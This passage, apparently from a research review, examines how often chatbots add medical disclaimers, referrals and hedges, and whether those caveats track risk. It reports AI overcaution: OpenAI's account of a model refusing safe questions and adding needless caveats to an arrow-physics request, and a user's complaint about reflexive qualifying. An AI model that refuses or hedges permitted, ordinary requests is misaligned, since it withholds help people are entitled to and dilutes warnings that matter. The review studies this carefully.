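The strongest evidence that the decline is real is that the rate fell in all four families. The headline numbers are less reliable because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 61% of its disclaimers were in answers about mental health. The model added disclaimers to 80.7% of those answers and to 0.3% of answers about drug safety. With a different mix of questions, the 2022 figure could have been almost anywhere between those two rates.

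The yearly averages also obscure when the change took place. Nine of the models date from 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of their 7.5% average. If every model counts equally, as the averages for 2023 and 2025 imply, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. Most of the 2024 models had therefore already dropped the disclaimer almost entirely, and Google's models did so a year later. Sharma and colleagues report a decline of 8.1 percentage points a year, but that is the slope of a line fitted to four yearly averages, the first of which is based on one model.

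They also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate on mammograms was 11.7% in the May 2024 version, 1.7% in the August version and 0% in the November version. A drop this fast in a single product looks more like the result of particular changes at OpenAI than of a gradual trend. The average rate for image answers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put disclaimers on 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about 26% of those about mammograms and skin.

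Sharma and colleagues deliberately didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't explicitly address the model's own limits. The decline in disclaimers is therefore compatible with models adding some other caveat to every medical answer.

### Referrals outlasted disclaimers

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. They wrote 19 case descriptions, mostly of conditions such as depression, panic disorder or schizophrenia. Each had three versions, written as if by a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, or the person affected. The models recommended consulting a professional in 85% of answers and included a disclaimer in 11%.

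The table shows two models from each of six developers, the older one first, answering people who described their own condition.

| Model | Included a disclaimer | Advised consulting a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 56% | 98% |
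| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 95% |

More than half of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across developers or generations. In several of the families above, the newer model adds disclaimers much less often than the older one. But Grok 3 added none in the earlier study, while its successor, Grok 4.3, added them to more than half of its answers to patients and relatives in this one.

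It would be risky to conclude that xAI brought disclaimers back, because the rate depends heavily on the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model in both studies, added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health when Sharma and colleagues tested it, but to 12% of answers to patients and 24% of answers to relatives when Flathers and colleagues did. That gap is more than twice the decline reported between 2022 and 2025. Sharma and colleagues used ordinary web searches, while Flathers and colleagues described a case and asked for a recommendation, which may make a model less likely to add "I am not a doctor".

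Referral rates varied little by comparison. For patients and relatives, only two of the 41 models, both from the French company Mistral, had rates clearly below 85%. Flathers and colleagues used an AI judge to count referrals, and it may have overcounted. In a sample of 200 answers, the judge found a referral in 85% and human coders in 74%, though the humans often disagreed with one another. Even 74% is far above the rate for disclaimers.

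However, a referral is sometimes a large part of the answer rather than a caveat. Someone who has been depressed for four months and asks what to do, for example, probably should see a professional. Most of the cases in the study were serious enough for treatment to be reasonable. A good adviser would also refer nearly everyone in such cases, so a referral rate near 100% can't by itself show that models refer everyone regardless of need.

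For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025 on 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. About 97% of the 908 answers told the user to consult a professional, sometimes only if the symptoms got worse, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer. Grok 3 had scored zero in the earlier count, but here it got the same median rating as the other models, an explicit recommendation to see a doctor. Both results can be right, because the two teams counted different kinds of sentences. Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest form of caution in each answer, so their figures don't show how many answers had both a disclaimer and a referral.

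Different definitions of a disclaimer probably explain some of the other contradictions. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found them in only 1% to 2% of its answers about chest X-rays by late 2024. The hip study's examples included telling the parent that the child's medical team must review the image, which is partly a referral. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but in only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included them in every text answer and in no answers about images. In the mental health study, however, the same generation of OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never included disclaimers in text answers.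 Until researchers apply one definition to one set of questions over several years, differences between studies are weak evidence of a trend, and only trends measured within a single study are informative.

Warnings about specific dangers seem to be the most uniform caveats. In the mental health study, 541 answers mentioned a benzodiazepine (a sedative that can cause dependence) for generalized anxiety, and 539 of them included a warning about dependence, a time limit or an explanation that it wasn't a first choice. The other two came from older models. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), between 94% and 99% of the plans from three models contained warnings, and all of them listed conditions under which the user shouldn't follow the plan. Many clinicians would want such warnings every time, so the rates show thoroughness as much as excess.

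Hedges are much less common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged without being asked to in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The study's figures imply that about 17% of all answers were hedged. Zhou and colleagues had found hedges or confident markers in only 5% of answers from 2023 models, but their questions were multiple-choice, so the difference is not evidence that hedging has increased. The results do suggest that models still hedge after preference training, even though reward models penalized hedges heavily in tests with short answers.

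### What OpenAI has said about caveats, and a user's complaint

Developers rarely publish caveat rates, but OpenAI has said that it wanted fewer caveats. In March 2026 it replaced ChatGPT's most-used model, GPT-5.2 Instant, with a version that it promised would answer directly, with "fewer disclaimers" and no "unnecessary caveats". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) attributes the change to user feedback that the older model sometimes refused safe questions or sounded "overly cautious or preachy".

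OpenAI illustrated the change with a request for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained that it could help with the physics but not with hitting a real target, then listed several safe alternatives before giving the equations. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the arrow's weight and the bow's strength and worked through an example. The older model's answer was partly a refusal, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the change in caveats. It also covers only one conversation, which OpenAI chose.

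If the company's account is accurate, users penalised unnecessary caveats strongly enough to change a product. The hypothesis assumes that this penalty is small. It may well be small for a paid rater who reads one answer and much larger for a user who sees the same preamble ten times a day. That user's complaints don't necessarily enter the preference data, but they can lead a company to change the data or the instructions.

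OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, gives no count of caveats before and after. The closest evidence comes from HealthBench, where the new model scored 4.0 percentage points higher on hedging when no further information could have resolved the doubt, but 10.1 points lower on asking for relevant details before referring the user to a professional. So a model with fewer caveats overall apparently got better at one kind of warranted hedge, while its referrals became more automatic. The average answer to a health question grew slightly, from 2,101 characters to 2,140.

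The new model also did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in tests of conversations about self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI didn't see more undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and it didn't connect the test results to the removal of caveats. The test results are still a reason to check whether a developer that announces fewer caveats has also removed useful ones.

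Eight months later, at least one user still saw too many caveats. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complained that models from OpenAI and Anthropic qualify or mildly dispute claims that are simply correct. In Horn's example, Claude Opus 5.5 called a claim literally wrong but "a weaker version of it" plausible. According to Horn, such language appears constantly and has little to do with whether the claim is true.

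Horn's post is one person's impression, with a single quotation and no count, and it had drawn no comments. It does describe hedging that the medical studies would miss, because the qualification is in the argument and not in a stock phrase like "I am not a doctor". A word count might miss it too. Horn offers three guesses about the cause: the models are avoiding flattery, they are imitating the way knowledgeable people talk, or training rewarded qualifications directly. Only the last guess is close to the hypothesis.

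### Other reasons for caveat rates to change

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which design changes led to the decline in disclaimers, because companies don't publish how their safety features work. The models in their study were chat models from large companies, and almost certainly all had some form of preference training. The decline therefore came from some difference in how the companies did that training, or from something else altogether, rather than from whether the models had it.

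The models that stopped adding disclaimers in 2024 may have done so because developers deleted disclaimers from the example answers used in training. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 versions suggests that example answers didn't cause the shift from hedges to confident wording, but it doesn't cover disclaimers, and no similar comparison exists for the 2024 models.

Training without raters can also change hedging. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared a base model with versions trained by either GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that developers often use on problems with checkable answers, or self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Under both methods, the frequency of words that express uncertainty changed far more than that of other words. The comparison used problems from a mathematics competition,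 where "maybe" can be a step in working something out rather than a caveat for the reader. Still, recent models go through a lot of such training, and some of their hedging may come from it.

The prompt alone can have a large effect. In the mental health study, the models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, but in only 66% of answers to clinicians with the same cases. Disclaimers fell from 14% to 6%. Liang and colleagues found that telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's raised its use of weasel words by 13.9%. A company can make such a change overnight through the system prompt, the hidden instructions it puts before every conversation. The two large disclaimer counts avoided the apps' system prompts by using the companies' programming interfaces, and Flathers and colleagues sent no system prompt. This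 makes their results better evidence about the models but weaker evidence about what people see in the ChatGPT or Gemini apps.

Companies also change models without changing their names. Three weeks before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone "more measured and grounded". A researcher who tested GPT-5.2 Instant in January and again in late February would have tested two different models. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) found that disclaimers and refusals to recommend a remedy clustered on certain dates and in certain chatbots, and depended less on the complaint the researchers described. The study concludes that changes to the chatbots were the more likely cause.

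The same study suggests that such disclaimers may protect companies from liability, and Reis and colleagues make a similar inference from how common referrals are. Neither has evidence from inside a company. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause, it would be odd for disclaimers to have nearly disappeared from most models while millions more people were starting to ask them about their health. Companies may, however, have moved the legal notice out of the answers. A permanent line under the chat box warning that the AI can make mistakes might protect a company as well as a disclaimer in every answer would, and counts made through programming interfaces would not have included it.

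Length, which OpenAI blamed for ChatGPT's early disclaimers, explains little of the variation in referrals. Grok 3's answers to patients averaged 785 words and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 215, yet 89% of each model's answers contained an explicit or urgent referral. Across all four models, Reis and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and how strongly it advised seeing a doctor. Nearly every answer included a referral, so there was little variation to explain, but models can evidently include one in a short answer.

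## Whether caveats track risk and what readers do with them

In the recent medical studies, most answers recommended seeing a professional, and few said that the model wasn't a doctor. To tell whether the caveats were indiscriminate, we would need to compare how often they appeared when they were needed (the hit rate) with how often they appeared when they weren't (the false-alarm rate), and neither figure shows this.

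A very high caveat rate limits how large the gap can be. About 97% of the answers Reis and colleagues collected advised the patient to consult a professional. If half of all the patients hadn't needed one, the false-alarm rate would have been at least 94%. If nearly all of them had needed one, a 97% caveat rate would be about right. Researchers therefore have to sort the questions by need before they can learn much from the caveat rate.

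Some scoring rules now cover both when an answer needs a disclaimer and when it doesn't. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models help people find information, gives full marks for a prominent, specific disclaimer where an answer takes the place of professional judgment, and for no disclaimer "where none is warranted". But it describes a failing answer only as high-stakes advice with no disclaimer or referral. An answer with a needless disclaimer fits neither description, so the grader has to decide how to score it.

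### Medical disclaimers by risk and by topic

Sharma and colleagues, who documented the fall in medical disclaimers, also compared images by risk. The high-risk images were chest X-rays with pneumonia, malignant skin conditions and mammograms in the two most suspicious categories. The low-risk images were normal X-rays, benign skin conditions and mammograms in the two least suspicious categories. Models put disclaimers on high-risk images significantly more often than on low-risk ones (p = 0.023). The test compared each model's rates for the two groups, so it shows that the difference tended to go in one direction, but not how large it was.

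In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of those in category 5, the most suspicious. There were 100 mammograms in each of five categories, so the rate for the other four must have averaged about 30%. A mammogram therefore had a 31% chance of being in category 5 if it came with a disclaimer and a 15% chance if it didn't, compared with 20% overall. The gap between suspicious and normal scans may have been wider, because category 4 is also suspicious.

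So these disclaimers carried a little information, which was lost when their use later declined. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 put no disclaimers on any of the images, so their false-alarm and hit rates were both zero.

The severity of a finding may not be the right test for whether it needs a disclaimer. A patient arguably needs one most when the model has misread the scan, for instance by calling a tumour normal. Sharma and colleagues didn't report disclaimers separately for correct and incorrect readings, but they found that models with higher diagnostic accuracy included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64 across all images and −0.70 for mammograms). This could mean that the weaker models appropriately included more. But newer models also included fewer disclaimers, and if they were more accurate as well, the correlation could simply reflect both changes over time. In either case, a comparison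 between models doesn't help someone who uses only one of them tell its correct readings from its incorrect ones.

In text answers, disclaimers seem to have depended more on the topic than on the danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 27.3% about symptoms and treatment, 13.7% about emergencies, 9.6% about test results and 0.3% about drug safety and interactions. Emergencies may be the cases that most warrant caution, yet disclaimers were less than half as common there as in the other four topics, which averaged about 30%. Wrong answers about drug interactions can also be dangerous. For example, someone who asks whether to take aspirin with a blood thinner and is wrongly told it is safe could bleed badly.

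Other models behaved differently. Gemini 1.5 Flash put disclaimers on 99% of its answers about test results, ten times GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate for the same questions. If both models had added disclaimers based on how dangerous a question was, their rates should have been closer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect company policies that focus on emotionally sensitive subjects.

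These figures still aren't hit and false-alarm rates, because each topic mixes serious questions with trivial ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have picked out the most dangerous mental health questions, or it might have reacted to words like "depression". A low rate in emergencies may also be defensible, because someone with crushing chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance" first, and Sharma and colleagues didn't count such advice.

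They recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the question. If every answer had a disclaimer, its presence would give users no information about risk, so any such information would have to come from the part that changes.

Referrals do vary with one relevant factor, the user's role. Flathers and colleagues found that the drop in referrals for clinicians was largest on questions about therapy and medication, where 56% and 58% of answers to clinicians recommended consulting a professional, compared with over 95% of answers to patients and relatives. All 41 models showed the same overall pattern. Clinicians usually need that advice less, so the drop of nearly 40 points shows some adjustment to need. More than half of the answers to clinicians on these topics still included the advice, although in some cases the model may have sensibly suggested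 a specialist.

Even a well-placed warning may not make an answer safe. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested three open models on questions about eating, varying the risk in the request and the signs that the user had an eating disorder. Gemma changed its behaviour markedly when those signs appeared, while Qwen complied most often. In a small share of cases, a model began with a warning or a recommendation to see a specialist and then gave dietary advice that was often unsafe, so a count of warnings would treat some unsafe answers as successes.

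### Hedges, accuracy and confidence

A hedge can track whether an answer is right or how sure the model is of it, and researchers have measured both. When a model is sure of a wrong answer, a hedge would help the reader but misstate the model's confidence.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question 20 more times. Confidence in a claim is the share of those answers that don't contradict it. They also had another model estimate how likely a reader would think the claim was, judging from the wording alone, and called this decisiveness. The score for an answer is

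faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average covers all the claims in the answer. Suppose a model states flatly that someone was born in 1961, but half of its repeated answers give another year. The claim scores 0.5. It would also score 0.5 if the model gave 1961 every time but worded it like a coin toss. The measure therefore penalises missing and superfluous hedges equally.

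To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores with equal weight on every level of confidence from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, which they use as the baseline. But a model that hedged indiscriminately, wording every claim as a 50% chance, would score 0.75, because its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average. Readers couldn't use those hedges to tell which claims the model was more confident in. A good score is therefore evidence of well-placed hedges only if decisiveness also rises and falls with confidence.

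All five OpenAI and Google models that Yona and colleagues tested scored below 0.75. When simply asked for a one-sentence answer, they scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, however unsure they were. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised their scores in some cases, and Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set of questions. Even in the best cases, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was weak. The models hedged some claims they were confident about and flatly stated others they were unsure of.

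*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 16 models on ten sets of questions, reached similar results. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their answers often sounded almost certain when their confidence was very low. The best of four simple requests for each set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

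Liu and colleagues also tested several versions of the same models, so their results bear on preference training. For each version, they calculated the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence. For Tülu 3 8B, it was 0.40 after training on example answers, −0.08 after preference training with DPO, and 0.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. It fell from 0.65 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to −0.09 in the instruction-trained version, and from 0.14 to 0.05 in the corresponding versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. Of the 16 correlations, only the 0.65 and the 0.40 were statistically significant, and both were for models without preference training.

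One would expect this if preference training weakened the link between hedging and doubt. But the correlations compare averages over whole sets of questions, so they show whether a model hedged more on sets where it was less sure, not whether it hedged the answers it was less sure of within a set. Tülu 3 8B's faithfulness score also hardly changed over the three stages (0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 when it wasn't asked to hedge).

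For accuracy, the closest measure to the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate comes from Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They trained a small model on people's ratings of how confident various phrases sound, then used it to score the wording of models' answers. From these scores they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the wording is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

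If a model had only one hedge, which it either used or left out, the AUROC would be

0.5 + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2.

An AUROC of 0.54 is therefore as informative as a single hedge with a gap of about 8 points, and 0.76 corresponds to a gap of about 52 points. The table shows results for two OpenAI models on three sets of factual questions. The last column gives the results when the models stated their confidence as a number instead.

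| Model and questions | Ordinary question | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b, NQ-Open | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In ordinary use, the wording of most of these answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. GPT-5 mini's 0.76 on SimpleQA is the exception, but Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence, so part of that result may come from questions the model declined to answer. The numbers in the last column are at least as good a guide as the wording in every row, and usually a much better one, so the models evidently had information about their own errors that their wording didn't reflect.

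The counts in *Wrong with Confidence* show hedges on 25% of errors and 11% of correct answers, so the hedging wasn't indiscriminate, but it missed most errors.

Different hedges could signal different degrees of doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used each phrase, rather than assuming that models use "perhaps" the way people do. A model that consistently used "perhaps" when it was 80% confident would therefore have done well.

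The models did not consistently use particular phrases for particular levels of confidence. Within a set of questions, the average confidence behind different phrases varied little, with a standard deviation of only 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ranked by confidence, the phrases kept roughly the same order from one set to another, but mainly because answers without a hedge differed from the rest. When Liu and Cohan left those answers out, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers may therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but they learn little more from whether it writes "probably" or "I think".

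The same phrase also went with different levels of confidence in different subjects. A reader who learned from one set of questions how confident GPT-5 was when it used a given hedge would have misjudged its confidence in another set by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 in the original set. Wrong answers tended to contain phrases associated with lower confidence, which again suggests that hedges track risk, but weakly.

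On short factual questions, then, models that haven't been told to hedge more often omit a needed hedge than add an unnecessary one. This counts against the hypothesis for that kind of caveat. These tests don't cover the qualifications Horn complained of, which appear in the middle of an argument and can't be checked against a single correct answer.

### A trivia game with a hedging assistant

To find out what readers do with hedges, Zhou and colleagues built a game around an AI assistant called Marvin. They chose questions about the capitals of little-known countries so that players would have to go by Marvin's wording. They first showed 25 people only the opening words of Marvin's answers. Players chose to rely on Marvin about 90% of the time when it sounded certain or made a plain statement, and to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it hedged. Readers therefore take an answer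 without a hedge as a confident one.

Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had chosen well. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin, or never did, would finish with zero points.

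For one group, Marvin hedged exactly when it was wrong. The other two groups saw five misplaced markers in the first 20 rounds and none in the last 30.

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched the answer | 97% over all 50 rounds | |
| Hedged five right answers | 66% | 98% |
| Sounded certain about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |

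Needless hedges hurt players' decisions more at first. A player who looked up all five needlessly hedged answers but got everything else right would have made good decisions in 75% of the early rounds. Players actually did so in 66%, so they must also have misjudged some answers whose wording was accurate. Once the needless hedges stopped, players did as well as the group that had never seen any.

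Players who had seen misplaced confidence did not recover fully. They had relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers, and after 30 rounds of accurate wording they reached only 86%. They also began to misread the hedges, relying on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the original test, although every hedged answer in their game was wrong.

This is some evidence against the claim that over-hedging does lasting harm, but the experiment tested that claim only mildly. Only five hedges in the whole game were misplaced. If half of the early answers were right, as in the game overall, Marvin hedged all ten wrong answers and five of the ten right ones in those rounds, a false-alarm rate of 50%. The indiscriminate model in the earlier calculation of how informative a caveat is had a rate of 95%. Two thirds of Marvin's hedged answers in those rounds were still wrong, so its hedges remained useful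 throughout.

The players also regained trust under favourable conditions. They found out at once whether each hedge had been needed, and the hedges then became perfectly reliable. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may never learn whether its caution was justified, and if the hypothesis is right, the needless caveats don't stop after 20 questions. The experiment therefore shows that readers can regain trust in hedges that have become accurate, but not how they respond to hedges that never do.

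Two features of the sample may also make the results look better than they are. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of players to filter out people who weren't trying, but this could also have removed the players most confused by the misplaced markers. All the players lived in the United States.

### Repeated alerts and long lists of side effects

Hospitals and clinics have much longer experience with unnecessary warnings. Their record systems interrupt doctors with alerts about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and earlier studies found that clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years.

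The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. If that relationship holds over a wider range, a clinician with 46% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one with the median of 26%.

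Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a stand-in for false alarms because they couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand. A repeated alert can still be informative, and a doctor who dismisses one may have good reason to. The study also compared clinicians without changing what they saw, so other differences between them could explain part of the effect. An actual change in alerts provides modest support for the effect. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts.

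The results give less support to the idea that people stop noticing a warning simply because they have seen it for a long time. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Another study they cite found a decline from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks for alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a trial. If informativeness matters more than novelty, rewording a stock disclaimer would help less than removing it where it isn't needed.

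Other evidence relies on self-reports from hospital staff. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Complaints about caveats may therefore understate the problem, since people who ignore every caveat have little reason to complain.

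The comparison with chatbots is weak in several ways. A hospital alert interrupts the doctor and usually demands a click, while readers can skip a caveat in a chatbot's answer, which makes it less annoying but perhaps easier to miss. Doctors can check an alert against their training and the patient's record, so many of their overrides are correct, but a patient who ignores a chatbot's warning often has nothing to check it against. The typical clinician in New York also received more than 4,000 reminders a year, far more than the medical caveats most chatbot users would see. A repeated alert has the same text each time, so it is a fair model for "I am not a doctor" but a poor one for a warning that names the drugs someone has asked about.

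Drug labels are closer in form to a chatbot's answer, since patients read them as text. According to Psychiatric News, Jon Duke and colleagues used software to extract the side effects from 5,602 American labels. The average label listed about 70, half listed 49 or more, and one listed 525. Labels for newer drugs listed more than those for older ones, even though the Food and Drug Administration had issued guidelines in 2006 to discourage exhaustive lists. These counts show how many warnings can accumulate, but not how readers interpret them.

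*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments, with 3,059 Americans, on how listing minor side effects alongside serious ones changes people's judgments of a drug. Some participants saw or heard only the serious side effects, and others also got minor ones, such as dry mouth and headache. In one experiment, people who saw the full list for an antidepressant rated the severity of its side effects 5.33 out of 7, compared with 5.74 for those who saw only the serious ones. The average effect across the experiments was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

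Inattention doesn't explain the result. In an experiment with a radio-style advertisement, people who heard the full list remembered more of the serious side effects than people who heard only those (3.18 on average, against 2.78), but still thought the drug less dangerous. Sivanathan and Kakkar argue that people average the items on a list instead of adding them up, so adding dry mouth to a list that includes stroke makes the drug seem less risky. When the researchers printed the serious side effects in large red type, including the minor ones made almost no difference to the rating, which was 5.84 with them and 5.85 without.

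Superfluous caveats could have the same effect even within a single answer. A reader who sees "never mix bleach with ammonia" among reminders to wear gloves, open a window and test a small area first might take the warning less seriously. But the minor side effects in these experiments were real, and participants rated the severity of a list rather than deciding whether to act on advice. The full list also had no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. An experiment with chatbot answers would need to measure whether readers still avoid mixing the two chemicals.

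## Correcting preference data and reward models

A developer whose model places caveats badly can keep preference training but edit the raters' choices or the reward model. In the earlier worked example, a reward model that did not take context into account added 0.41 to the score of any answer with a caveat, and training raised the caveat rate to 94% on every kind of prompt. Subtracting 0.41 from the score of every answer with a caveat would return the rate to the original 20% on every kind of prompt. Readers would then see fewer caveats without learning more from each one. To make caveats discriminative, a repair has to score them higher on prompts that warrant them than on prompts that don't.

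### Matched pairs of prompts

The most direct approach is to train the reward model on the same caveat in two nearly identical cases, one where it belongs and one where it doesn't. Suppose two people ask what dose of ibuprofen to take for a sprained ankle. One says they take no other medicines, and the other says they take warfarin, a blood thinner. The developer writes one answer that gives the usual dose and a second that also says to ask a doctor first because of the risk of bleeding. The developer then labels the answer with the caveat as better for the person on warfarin and the plain answer as better for the other person.

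Across such pairs, the caveat wins exactly half the time. A reward model that ignored the prompt would learn a bonus for the caveat of ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero, and its average loss would be 0.69, no better than guessing. If raters agreed with the intended choice 95% of the time, a reward model that used the prompt could lower that loss to 0.20. But if the pairs were unbalanced and the caveat won 60% of the comparisons, a reward model that ignored the prompt would again learn a bonus of 0.41.

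Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a related method, counterfactual data augmentation, on the five features they had studied in reward models. They searched the training data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. They then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the original winner was labeled better than the rewritten loser. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the new data wouldn't differ too much from the old.

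After the correction, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and their accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 3.8 points for flattery and 4.7 for lists. Before the correction, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often than people did, so a further penalty overcorrected them.

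Caveats would probably have the same problem as lists, since people want them in some answers and not in others. In these data the answer with the feature always loses, so training on them penalizes the feature everywhere. That does little harm for vagueness, which is rarely an advantage, but it would reduce needed caveats (hits) as well as unneeded ones (false alarms). The adversarial data collection that Ouyang and colleagues proposed would have the same fault if developers collected only easy questions and no hard ones on which the hedged answer won.

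Movva and colleagues warn that models may overgeneralise in the same way from existing data. A model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty instead of helping where it can. A model trained on Community Alignment may learn to avoid mentioning sustainability even when the user asks about it. They suggest that developers sample answers that guard against such associations. Matched pairs would be one way to do this.

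Matched pairs also have weaknesses. Someone with the right expertise has to decide which prompts warrant the caveat. A reward model could also learn to react to the word "warfarin" without learning about drug interactions in general, so the pairs would need to cover many dangers and many ways of describing them.

### Relabelling comparisons

Developers can also correct choices already in a dataset. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals on LMArena. They found that in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, and users overwhelmingly preferred the other, which often contained unsafe content. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the result.

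The reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% with no swaps to 46.2% with 1,000. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model's scores on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original margin of error. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's rankings after the swaps, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points.

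Applying this method to caveats is an extrapolation. It worked for refusals because the strongest examples of the feature were mostly refusals that the request warranted. The strongest examples of a caveat feature may be only the longest or most anxiously worded caveats. The method also derives its features from the two answers without using the prompt, so a caveat feature wouldn't show whether the question called for a caveat. A developer would need to judge that separately for each prompt, then swap the preferred and rejected answers wherever an answer with a needed caveat lost or one with an unnecessary caveat won.

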